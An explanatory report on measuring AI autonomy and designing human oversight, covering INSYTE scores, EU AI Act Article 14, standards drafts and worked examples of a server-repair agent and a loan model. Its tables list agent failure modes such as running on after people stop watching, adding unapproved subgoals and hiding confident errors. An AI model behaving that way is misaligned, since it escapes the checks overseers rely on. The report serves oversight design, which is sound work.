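INSYTE comes closest to covering all the properties, but many of its scores measure something slightly different from the properties themselves. Its environmental scores measure which surroundings a system can handle, and only indirectly how well the system understands them. It defines adaptiveness as the ability to cope with change, so a system can score quite well without changing its own behaviour. No scheme directly scores how fast a system acts or how reliable its confidence is.

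### A server-repair agent scored both ways

Suppose an agent repairs the servers behind the retailer's website. When an alert arrives, it reads the logs and then restarts services or edits settings, usually within 20 seconds. It keeps notes between runs. It states its confidence in each repair and calls an engineer if its confidence is below 70%. An engineer reads the agent's log once a week.

On the ladder of user roles, the agent is at level 4 because it involves an engineer only when it can't solve a problem by itself. A 30-line script that restarts one service when it stops responding, and calls an engineer after three failed attempts, is also at level 4. The two have different INSYTE scores, though another assessor might set those scores slightly differently.

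| INSYTE dimension | Agent | Script | Reason for the agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 4 | 0 | Its model learned mostly from unlabelled text, and its goal is to "keep the website running" |
| Adaptiveness | 3 | 1 | It can work out new repairs, but mostly waits for alerts |
| Breadth | 3 | 0 | It does a few kinds of task, each in several variants |
| Depth | 3 | 1 | Some steps are routine, while others need a diagnosis |
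| Environmental diversity | 4 | 1 | Many services, programs and users affect each other |
| Environmental dynamism | 5 | 2 | Traffic and faults change often and quickly |
| Independence from intervention | 4 | 4 | An engineer steps in occasionally |
| Independence from oversight | 4 | 4 | An engineer reviews the log every week |

The script can do so little that an engineer could test all its behaviour in an afternoon, but nobody can test everything the agent might do. For example, the agent might fix a memory error by giving one program more memory, which stops the alert but leaves too little for the database on the same machine. A weekly log review may be enough for the script, but it could leave the agent's mistake in place for days. Because both systems have the same level, the level gives the retailer no reason to treat them differently.

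The profile also leaves out information that an overseer needs:

- **Speed.** If the agent waited ten minutes before each edit, an engineer would have time to stop it, but its eight scores would stay the same.
- **Notes.** If the agent wrongly noted that a restart cures all checkout errors, it could repeat the mistake for months. Its adaptiveness score would probably be 3 with or without the notes.
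- **Confidence.** An agent that is right 60% of the time when it reports 95% confidence can have the same profile as a well-calibrated one. With the first agent, the 70% rule would let many bad repairs through.
- **Permissions.** Permission to edit payment settings would hardly change the profile, but a mistake could stop every sale.

### Whether people give the same system the same score

A level is of little use if it depends on who assigns it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In late 2020, 361 people recruited through the crowdwork website Mechanical Turk each used one of four frameworks to classify AI systems from short descriptions, making 1,831 classifications in total. Aiken counted a rating as consistent if at least 65% of people chose the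 same level, and as accurate if that level also matched the experts' choice.

Three of the frameworks used only two properties, autonomy and impact. With the best of these, people rated impact consistently and accurately for five of eight systems, but autonomy for only two. On average, each person got 73% of the impact ratings and 48% of the autonomy ratings right. Guessing among the three levels would have got about 33% right.

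The wording of the levels made some difference. The best framework named its autonomy levels "perception", "decision" and "action", after what the system does without a person. Frameworks with vaguer labels, such as "high", "medium" and "low", did worse. A table summarising the levels also helped.

The fourth framework had nine properties, and people rated 51% of them consistently. They agreed on the autonomy of only one of its seven systems, a program that predicts drug interactions for scientists to evaluate. 76% rated its autonomy "medium", while the experts rated it "low". Agreement among assessors therefore doesn't guarantee that they are right, although the experts themselves sometimes disagreed.

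These results probably understate how well trained assessors would do, because most participants knew little about AI and had only a few sentences about each system. The 65% threshold is also fairly strict. When Aiken lowered it to just over half, the share of consistent autonomy ratings more than doubled in the best two-property framework. A separate group of 11 US government personnel also agreed more often on impact (57% of ratings) than on autonomy (29%), but the group is too small to show much. If the pattern holds, regulators may be able to apply a rule based on possible harm more consistently than one based on autonomy.

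There is less evidence for INSYTE. Porter and colleagues asked 16 researchers and practitioners, in two rounds, to score systems from fields such as healthcare and aviation. In the first round, four of seven participants said the process took "some effort" or less. After revisions, all nine in the second round said so. Fifteen of the 16 thought INSYTE could be useful in their work. The study measured whether people could use the framework and liked it, but doesn't report how often two people gave the same system the same scores. Some participants found it hard to choose between levels 2 and 3, and one wasn't sure whether the user of a decision-support tool counted as part of the system.

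A worked example in the same paper suggests that assessors could easily disagree. CLARA is an assistant that phones patients, and its most advanced version can order tests and prescribe medicine. Porter and colleagues give this version the top score for independence from intervention, even though a clinician must sign off those actions. An assessor who counted the sign-off as an intervention would score it much lower.

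The same level number can also mean different things in different industries. A Level 3 car relies on a person to take over if necessary, but in one maritime scheme, a Level 3 ship does not. A manager who applied the car scale to such a ship could overstaff its control room. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because it could leave a car with nobody ready to take over.

### Arguments for and against ladders

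Some researchers, including Bradshaw and colleagues, whom Pittman cites, reject ladders altogether and consider discrete levels of autonomy meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. Critics often complain that a ladder makes the top look like the goal, and some think the car industry's levels have encouraged a constant push for more autonomy. Profiles don't entirely avoid this problem, because a larger shape on a radar chart can easily look like a better product. Porter and colleagues warn that a higher score isn't necessarily better, but they also suggest that engineers could use the chart to tell a boardroom "the plan is to move to Level 5 in this dimension".

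Ladders also tend to mix what a system can do with what its owner permits. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that earns money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs a user to click "approve" first. If the user always clicks, the risks are similar despite the different levels. INSYTE has the same weakness, because its independence scores cover both the system's ability and its intended use. A component that drives cars through junctions scores 0 for independence from oversight, because it is at an early stage and needs constant safety monitoring. CLARA scores 1 largely because regulations require clinicians to review its work. An overseer who saw only these scores couldn't tell which system was immature and which was strictly regulated.

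The case for profiles is stronger when properties interact. One of INSYTE's evaluators mentioned the danger of putting a rigidly specified system into a very dynamic world. In the server-repair example, someone who sees a 5 for dynamism and a 4 for independence from oversight should ask whether weekly reviews are frequent enough. A profile shows this combination, which a single level can't, but the reader still has to know which combinations matter. Porter and colleagues mostly leave that to future work.

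Profiles also take more effort. INSYTE works best when people with different kinds of expertise score a system together, which a small retailer may not be able to arrange. A profile also has no built-in threshold at which more oversight becomes necessary, and a regulator can't write a rule for each of the 1.68 million possible patterns.

Porter and colleagues suggest that regulators and insurers could calculate an overall risk score from the profile, but this would largely turn it back into a ladder. The repair agent's scores average 3.75. An agent that scored 5 for breadth and depth, 1 for dynamism, and otherwise the same as the repair agent would also average 3.75, but its overseers would have much more time to react.

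The advice for doubtful cases is to pick the higher of two levels to avoid underestimating the risk. This makes sense for underspecification, but it could backfire for adaptiveness, because a higher score may lead the owner to expect the system to handle changes that it can't.

A workable compromise is to keep the separate scores and set thresholds for a few of them. The retailer could require a fresh review of any system that scores 4 or more on both dynamism and independence from oversight. The repair agent would need the review, but the script wouldn't. A ladder of levels is still useful when people need the answer to one simple question, such as whether a driver has to keep watching the road.

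### Tracking movement across thresholds

Both ladders and profiles usually describe a system at one moment. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, propose tracking how a system changes along three dimensions: who has the authority to decide, how independently the system works, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. Regulators would set thresholds on these dimensions and adjust them as evidence comes in.

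The main illustration is a system that helps dispatch ambulances and other emergency services. At first, human dispatchers make most decisions and it is clear who is responsible. As the city uses the system more widely, it does more in real time, and responsibility spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers. Its official category may stay the same. Something similar has happened in lending, where reviewers increasingly deferred to credit-scoring programs that were officially meant only to support their decisions.

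Engin and Hand don't want to abolish categories, because people need them to make decisions. They compare their approach to body mass index, where doctors apply the categories "overweight" and "obese" at 25 and 30 on a continuous scale. But height and weight are much easier to measure than autonomy. Suppose an assessor picks the right level 60% of the time, and is one level too high or one too low 20% of the time each. The chance that two independent assessments of an unchanged system differ is:

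> 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 56%

More than half of the repeat assessments would therefore show a change that hadn't happened. Counting events avoids some of this noise. The retailer could track the share of incidents in which the repair agent edits settings instead of restarting a service. If that share rose from 5% in January to 30% in June, the agent would be making more consequential decisions, even if its permissions and official level were the same. An engineer would still have to read some of the incidents, because the faults themselves might have changed.

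Thresholds on counts can also be too sensitive, and Engin and Hand warn against rules that react to minor fluctuations. Suppose the agent handles 40 incidents a month, its true rate of edits is a steady 15%, and a monthly rate above 20% triggers a review. Chance alone would trigger a review in about 14% of months, so the retailer would have an 83% chance of at least one unnecessary review in a year. If the rule required two consecutive months above 20%, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 2% for any given pair of months, but a real change would take a month longer to trigger a review.

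## What laws and official guidance require

The EU AI Act requires oversight to match a system's level of autonomy, but it does not provide a scale for measuring autonomy. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If a vendor sells a retailer a program that ranks job applicants, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

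### Where autonomy counts in the EU AI Act

The Act's definition of an AI system, in Article 3, mentions both autonomy and adaptiveness; *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes it in full. A system only "may" exhibit adaptiveness, so one that no longer learns also qualifies. Recital 12, in the European Commission's edition, explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which even a mail model that only drafts letters has. The recital excludes systems that follow rules written solely by people, so the 30-line script that restarts a web service is outside the Act even though it runs all night unsupervised.

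Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. It can qualify as a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or as a safety component of one. Otherwise, its provider must intend it for a listed use in one of eight areas, such as employment or education. The program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application. The retailer's mailbox system probably isn't, even if it sends 10,000 letters a month that nobody reads first, unless its advice on medicines makes it a medical device. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk.

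Autonomy matters more when the Commission considers adding a use to the list. Under *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a new use must fall within one of the existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override a harmful decision. It must separately consider how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed. The Commission still couldn't add the mailbox, however independently it ran, because a shop's correspondence isn't in any of the eight areas.

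Autonomy can also create duties for the developer of the underlying model. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a general-purpose model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated as a model with "systemic risk". If it is, its developer has to assess and reduce those risks. This rule concerns what the model can do, whereas Article 14, the Act's main provision on human oversight, concerns a system with a particular intended use.

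### What Article 14 requires

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

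Article 14 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table shows how each one applies to the hiring program and lists a system property that can make it difficult.

| The overseer must be able to | With the hiring program | Property that can make this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour | Know that the vendor hardly tested it on people with career breaks, and notice if their scores fall | Adaptability, because the limits may change |
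| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that recruiters tend to accept the ranking | External supervision, if recruiters have little time for each case |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "70" is a rank or a probability | Self-assessment, if the probability is poorly calibrated |
| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | Interview someone the program ranked last | Responsiveness, if the rejection has already gone out |
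| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Pause the program without sending the queued rejections | Persistence, if a scheduled task keeps running |

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this two-person requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

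None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and delayed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Article 14 will now apply to the listed uses, including hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some products if existing safety law protects people at least as well, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

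### What the Act leaves open

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's "level of autonomy", among other factors, but it doesn't define any levels or specify which measures a higher level requires. Suppose two vendors sell programs that each automatically reject 500 of 1,000 applicants. The first vendor has a recruiter confirm all 500 rejections, which takes almost 17 hours at two minutes each. The second has a recruiter check a random 50, which takes less than two hours. If 20 of the rejections (4%) are mistakes, the second recruiter will find two of them on average. Both vendors could call their measures commensurate, and Article 14 doesn't specify whether 18 undetected mistakes are too many.

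The Act also doesn't rank its three factors. A program that only advises a judge has little autonomy but is used in a very serious context, while one that schedules interviews has a lot of autonomy but is used in a much less serious context. A provider has to decide which program needs more oversight.

Compliance is hard to test, a problem that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses. An inspector can quickly confirm that a program has a stop button, but would have to run a trial with real staff to learn whether overseers notice errors and press it in time. Article 14 sets no pass mark for such a trial.

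The open wording is defensible because a fixed scale could go out of date. A rule tied to exact levels might also produce arbitrary results, since Aiken's participants rated autonomy much less accurately than impact. But someone still has to turn "commensurate" into specific requirements a vendor can build to, and the EU left much of that work to standards bodies.

### European standards by December 2026

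A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. Providers may comply in other ways, but then they must show that they comply.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on how a provider manages quality. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the human oversight standard as still under development.

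The oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, reached public consultation in Germany on 7 August 2026, and comments closed on 7 October. It is mainly for providers and covers every sector, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has no scale of autonomy. The draft has clauses on identifying risk scenarios and on the "reaction timeframe", and it divides oversight measures into three categories:

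- **Retrospective review.** People examine what the system has already done.
- **Alert-triggered intervention.** People step in when something warns them.
- **Continuous monitoring.** People watch while the system works.

Other clauses cover cases where it is technically infeasible for humans to intervene in real time, overloaded overseers, and testing for automation bias. This structure seems more useful to a designer than a ladder, because the designer can immediately rule out some measures based on the time available to react.

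A companion draft on risk management addresses autonomy more directly, requiring providers to consider the level of autonomy as one of a system's characteristics, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). For an agent, this means deciding which actions need a person and which the agent may carry out alone.

The drafts could still change. To speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation are then held for the next edition. If the oversight draft takes this route, critics' objections may not affect the version that providers first use. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's involvement in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the standards are developed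 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Until the standard is ready, providers can use guidance on each paragraph of Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. ISO and IEC are also drafting international guidance on human oversight, listed in DIN's *Information technology* (2025). Following either document does not give a provider the presumption of conformity.

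DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that two groups advising the Commission called in November for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. High autonomy would be enough by itself, so the retailer's mailbox might qualify. The groups' statement is advice and creates no duty.

### The OECD, Singapore, NIST and the UK

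The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four levels of action autonomy in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022). At the lowest level, a person acts on the system's output. At the second, the system acts if a person agrees. At the third, it acts unless a person vetoes the action, and at the highest, it acts with no human involvement. The framework also records whether a model continues to evolve in use. It gives policymakers a way to describe systems, but no level triggers any duty.

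Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, asks organisations to consider an agent's autonomy, its access to data and outside systems, and whether its actions are reversible. They should then limit its tools and permissions and decide which actions a person must approve, particularly irreversible or high-stakes ones. For example, an agent could read a database freely but need approval to delete it. Organisations should also audit whether human oversight still works, because approvers can become careless. The framework is voluntary, but an organisation that ignores it is still liable under ordinary law for what its agents do.

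NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It focuses on security, how agents from different companies work together, and how an agent proves its identity and authority to act. An overseer needs that proof to find out, for example, which agent issued a refund and who allowed it. NIST hasn't tied any duties to levels of autonomy, and its standards bind a company only if a law or contract refers to them.

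The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a binding law that covers only road vehicles, says a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel this way safely and legally. A company then takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences. They become responsible again once the car has signalled them to take over and they have had enough time to do so. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

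This could be a model for liability beyond cars. If a supplier advertised an agent as needing no monitoring, the supplier would be responsible for what the agent did unmonitored and couldn't blame a customer for not watching. The comparison is weaker for agents that can do many jobs. A carmaker knows its car will be used for driving, and the government checks the car first, but a retailer may connect an agent to systems the supplier has never seen. A fair rule would probably have to divide responsibility according to who granted the permission that led to the harm.

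| Rule or guidance | What it takes into account | What follows | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Autonomy, risks and context, for high-risk systems | Oversight in proportion to them | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's autonomy and use of tools, among other factors | Possible designation as a systemic risk, with duties to manage it | Yes, already |
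| OECD framework | Action autonomy and whether the model evolves | A description of the system | No |
| Singapore's framework | Autonomy, access and reversibility | Limited permissions and approval at checkpoints | No |
| NIST's initiative | Agents' security, identity and authority | Voluntary standards | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Whether the vehicle can drive safely with nobody monitoring it | Responsibility for the driving moves to a company | Yes, once fully in force |

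### Whether required oversight is incompatible with independent agents

Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, describe a "human oversight paradox", in which legal requirements for human control conflict with the autonomy of AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude more mildly that the Act's approach to oversight seems ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. If a person had to approve everything an agent did, its owner would lose much of the benefit of using it.

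Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. I don't think it requires them to approve each output before it takes effect. Providers must take the system's level of autonomy into account, which would make little sense if high-risk systems weren't allowed to act by themselves. An overseer may also "reverse" an output, so the system may sometimes have acted first. The rule on biometric identification also supports this reading, because there the legislators explicitly required people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it.

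The history of the rule supports this reading. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal site In Principle, traces the requirement to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. According to those guidelines, human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. They also describe a looser arrangement in which people oversee a system's overall activity and decide when to use it.

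In an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop for a month. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. A shop like this isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply. But looser oversight, such as a minimum price for each item and a daily look at the accounts, would probably have prevented most of the losses while still letting the agent choose its own stock. This is easier to see in hindsight, and staff would have had to set the minimum before the first employee asked for a discount.

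Overseers must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", which could be read as a right to intervene in every case and does rule out some designs. If an agent's action is too fast to stop and impossible to reverse, an overseer can't override it once it starts, so the provider would have to delay it, require approval or make it reversible. An agent that ranks applicants and holds its rejections for a day could comply, while one that irrevocably gives the job to someone else within a second probably couldn't. Agents can still act independently when their actions can be stopped or reversed.

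No court has tested this reading, since Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Commission also describes its views on agents as preliminary.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. This objection is harder to answer. Under Article 14, the provider identifies the oversight measures before the sale. If the retailer later gives the hiring agent access to company email and payroll, the recruiter may have a stop button that covers the rankings but not the salaries.

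## Designing oversight from a system's properties

A vendor can plan oversight only for the uses it foresees, so whoever deploys the system has to plan for any others. The procedure below starts with the possible harm, because a good demonstration makes it easy to forget how much damage one mistake could cause.

1. **Fix the possible harm.** List the kinds of action the system could take. For each, note the worst plausible result, who would suffer it and whether anyone could undo it. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. It can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can destroy a legitimate message for good.
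2. **Score the properties.** Score the whole installation, including its tools and stored notes, as it would behave if nobody stepped in.
3. **Find the weakest property.** This is the one whose failure nothing else would catch, which needn't be the one with the lowest score. An average would hide it.
4. **Choose the kind of oversight.** If people can't act before the harm is done, live intervention is ruled out, and limits, delays and automatic cut-offs have to do the work. The overseers need checking too. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a reviewer who lacks competence, information or enough time shouldn't count as oversight at all.
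5. **Set permissions.** Remove any permission that the chosen oversight can't cover.
6. **Name the evidence that would loosen or tighten the arrangement.** Do this before the system starts, or a quiet month will become an argument for more autonomy. Zeltser's matrix also records who answers for the system and when the permission expires.

If the remaining risk is too high after step 5, the owner has to return to step 4 or leave the system switched off.

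The table matches each property to a typical failure and a measure against it.

| Property | Failure it brings | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| External supervision | The overseer approves out of habit | Plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches |
| Situated understanding | The system gives a sound answer to the wrong situation | Narrow the operating domain; give the overseer facts the system lacks |
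| Responsiveness | Harm occurs before anyone can act, or the system acts on stale data | Set limits in advance, delay irreversible actions, flag old data |
| Adaptability | The system no longer behaves as it did in tests | Re-test each version; make stored notes expire |
| Self-assessment | Confident errors never reach a person | Check results independently; sample the cases the system didn't defer |
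| Persistence | The system keeps running after people stop watching | Set expiry dates and a budget for the whole job |
| Planning and choice of goals | The system adds subgoals nobody approved | Review the plan, and any new subgoals at each checkpoint |

Oversight measures can interfere with each other. If a system defers more cases because its confidence is unreliable, its reviewers have less time for each one.

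### Four oversight modes for critical infrastructure

For step 4, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) offers four modes of oversight for power grids, transport, hospitals and similar services, particularly where AI controls robots or other machines.

| Mode | What people do | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing routinely; designers build in safety limits and fallbacks | Routine work, and reactions too fast for people, such as balancing a grid's load within milliseconds |
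| Human on the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | Stable operation, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore a failed service |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and thresholds for calling in people | Crises that require political, legal or ethical trade-offs |

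One installation may use several modes or switch between them. For robots that inspect pylons and pipelines, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend people on or in the loop, with people in command during a large outage. In hospitals, the default is a person in the loop. Space robots may have to be fully automated because signals take too long to arrive.

The modes aren't quite alternatives, since someone still has to set the limits for a fully automated grid. The criteria can also conflict. A grid reacts within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to approve each action, but an error could black out a city. Sharma and Pursiainen allow full automation of the grid only if engineers have made it safe by design.

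Switching modes is also difficult. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI performs poorly in events unlike its training data, so an operator shouldn't rely on the AI alone to detect the start of a crisis. People also make worse judgments under stress, and a stream of alerts can overwhelm them. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore recommend simulations and exercises, but they haven't tested the four modes in practice.

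### Separating autonomy from agency

Step 5 is easier if the designer keeps two choices apart. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use "autonomy" for how far a system works without people and "agency" for what it can perceive and affect. Agency in this sense is close to permissions. Its five levels are:

1. reasoning about text that somebody supplies;
2. using safe local tools;
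3. reading outside sources;
4. making changes that are cheap to undo;
5. making changes that are costly to undo, such as payments.

A designer can set autonomy and agency separately, but a system that people rarely correct should usually have less agency. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run alone because it can't change any official record. An agent that updates databases and sends formal notices can be acceptable if a person triggers each step.

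Safin and Balta describe six ways to adjust a design. Three of them change how much people are involved:

- **Checkpoints** always pause the work at a fixed step.
- **Escalation** lets the agent call a person when it judges that it can't proceed.
- **Delegation** gives a subtask to another agent, which reduces human involvement.

The other three change what the agent can do:

- **Tool provisioning** adds or removes tools.
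- **Tool fencing** makes a tool reject requests outside set limits, whatever the model asks for.
- **Write staging** saves a change as a draft until someone or something confirms it.

In Safin and Balta's account, whether an action can be undone depends on the action, regardless of who approves it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead describes reversibility as falling when autonomy rises. Safin and Balta's account is clearer, because a deleted database is just as hard to recover if an engineer approved the deletion.

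People can disagree about which actions are reversible. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent sorts documents for a public body and emails each to the responsible unit. Once the sorting became accurate enough, the designers removed the checkpoint before each email but kept escalation for doubtful cases. They treated the emails as reversible because the recipients would notice mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists sending an external email as irreversible. A colleague who receives an invoice by mistake can forward it, but emailing a medical report to a stranger discloses private information, which can't be undone. The designer therefore has to consider who receives each message and what it contains.

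### The server-repair agent

The retailer's server-repair agent, which scored high for both dynamism and independence from oversight, handles about 40 incidents a month and usually acts within 20 seconds. Its response times add up to about 13 minutes a month. If an engineer took ten minutes to approve each repair, the delays would add 400 minutes of website trouble a month. Requiring approval for every repair would therefore lose most of the benefit of using the agent.

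The agent's weakest property is self-assessment. If it is confident in a bad repair, an engineer may not see the mistake until the weekly log review, and by then the agent may have recorded the repair as a success and repeated it.

The retailer can add a separate program that tests the website after every edit. The program should check whether the original alert has stopped, whether customers can log in and pay, and whether the database has enough memory. If a test fails, the program restores the old setting and calls an engineer. The agent's notes can expire after 30 days unless an engineer confirms them.

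| Action | Worst plausible result | Can anyone undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Customers' data end up in the agent's notes | Not if the data leave the company | Allowed, with personal data masked |
| Restart a service | A short outage, or endless restarts | Yes | Allowed, up to three times per incident |
| Edit a listed setting | The website stops | Yes, from a saved copy | Allowed, one edit at a time, with the automatic test |
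| Edit payment settings | Money goes to the wrong account | Only partly | An engineer approves each edit |
| Delete data | Permanent loss | Not reliably | Not allowed |

This puts engineers on the loop, with automatic limits for the first few minutes. If 15% of incidents involve an edit, there are about six edits a month, so an engineer can read every one the next morning. These reviews should catch some of the damage the automatic test misses, such as a setting that slows the site a little more each day.

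The arrangement follows a rule in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations. When an agent only advises, the main risks are that it wastes time or misleads people. When it acts, the main risks are unsafe changes, late rollbacks and actions that are hard to audit, so the checks must be stricter. The survey describes this rule as qualitative, not as a measurement.

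For step 6, the retailer could withdraw permission to edit settings after two automatic reversals in a month. It could also limit each new model to restarts until the model has passed a replay of past incidents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a useful measure for such replays. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of repeated runs of one task, then:

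> consistency on that task = (2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The first succeeds in four runs out of five on every incident, so its consistency is 0.36. The second always solves the same 80% of incidents and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. An engineer can stop giving the second agent the kinds of incident it fails on, but can't predict when the first will fail.

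Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. The models' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks. Better calibration in a newer model is therefore not enough reason to remove the automatic test.

### The same model deciding on loans

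Suppose a bank uses the same model to assess personal loans. Applicants can wait two days, so officers have time to approve each decision. If the bank gets 60 applications a day and an officer spends 20 minutes on each, the work takes 20 hours a day and requires about three officers.

The harm is also different, because a wrongly rejected loan applicant may lose a flat, and approving the loan a month later won't bring it back. The error is hard to detect because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, whereas a broken website soon sets off an alarm.

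The weakest property here is probably situated understanding. The model may have data showing that an applicant's income fell for six months but no record that the applicant was on parental leave. An automatic test like the one for the website can't catch this, because no simple measurement shows whether the decision was right. An officer can catch it by phoning the applicant and asking why their income fell.

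People's rights also limit what the bank may automate. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that a person must review every decision with legal effect on someone, whatever the review costs. They cite Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Their rule is a little stricter than Article 22, which allows exceptions such as explicit consent, though even then the applicant can ask for a person to intervene. Diebel and colleagues, cited by Safin and Balta, found that people consider fully delegated decisions less fair than those in which a person takes part, though this does not show that delegated decisions are less accurate.

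The bank should therefore have an officer approve every decision before it is sent. The model can read the application, check the arithmetic and draft an assessment, but it can't send a decision or carry notes from one applicant to the next. To limit automation bias, officers could record their own view of a random tenth of applications before seeing the model's assessment.

The bank could save time by letting the model approve loans alone and sending only the proposed rejections to officers. But a wrong approval can push a borrower into debt, and the officers would see only people the model had already marked as bad risks.

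If a bank's loan officers agree with its lending model 98% of the time, the model may be right, or the officers may be copying it. The bank would learn more by lending to a few randomly chosen borderline applicants it would otherwise reject and seeing how many repay. It should tighten oversight if appeals succeed much more often for one group than for others.

Both deployments use the same model, but the retailer chose the risk of a bad repair and bears most of the loss if one happens. An applicant who is wrongly rejected suffers much of the harm without having chosen to use the model.

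### Balancing harm against the cost of review

Neither design settles how many actions people should review when they can't review them all. Darapaneni and colleagues propose choosing the share that minimises the total cost:

> T(a) = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

T(a) is the expected cost per action, *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of one review and *h* is the basic expected harm from an unreviewed action. The factor β represents how errors spread, so the harm per action rises as more actions go unreviewed. The cost is lowest when:

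> a = (c − h) / (2 × β × h)

If the result is above 1, no review is worthwhile. If the harm *h* is at least as large as the review cost *c*, people should review everything. With β at 1.5, the best share to leave unreviewed is about 8% when *h* is 80% of *c*, and 78% when *h* is 30% of *c*.

The formula shows why partial review may be better than reviewing everything or nothing, but several of its assumptions are weak. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the parameters. The result is also sensitive to them. Raising harm from 30% of the review cost to a third lowers the best unreviewed share from 78% to 67%.

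The formula also assumes that review prevents all harm. If review prevents only a share *d* of the harm, the numerator becomes c − d × h. As with the deferral rule, a worse reviewer then leads to less review.

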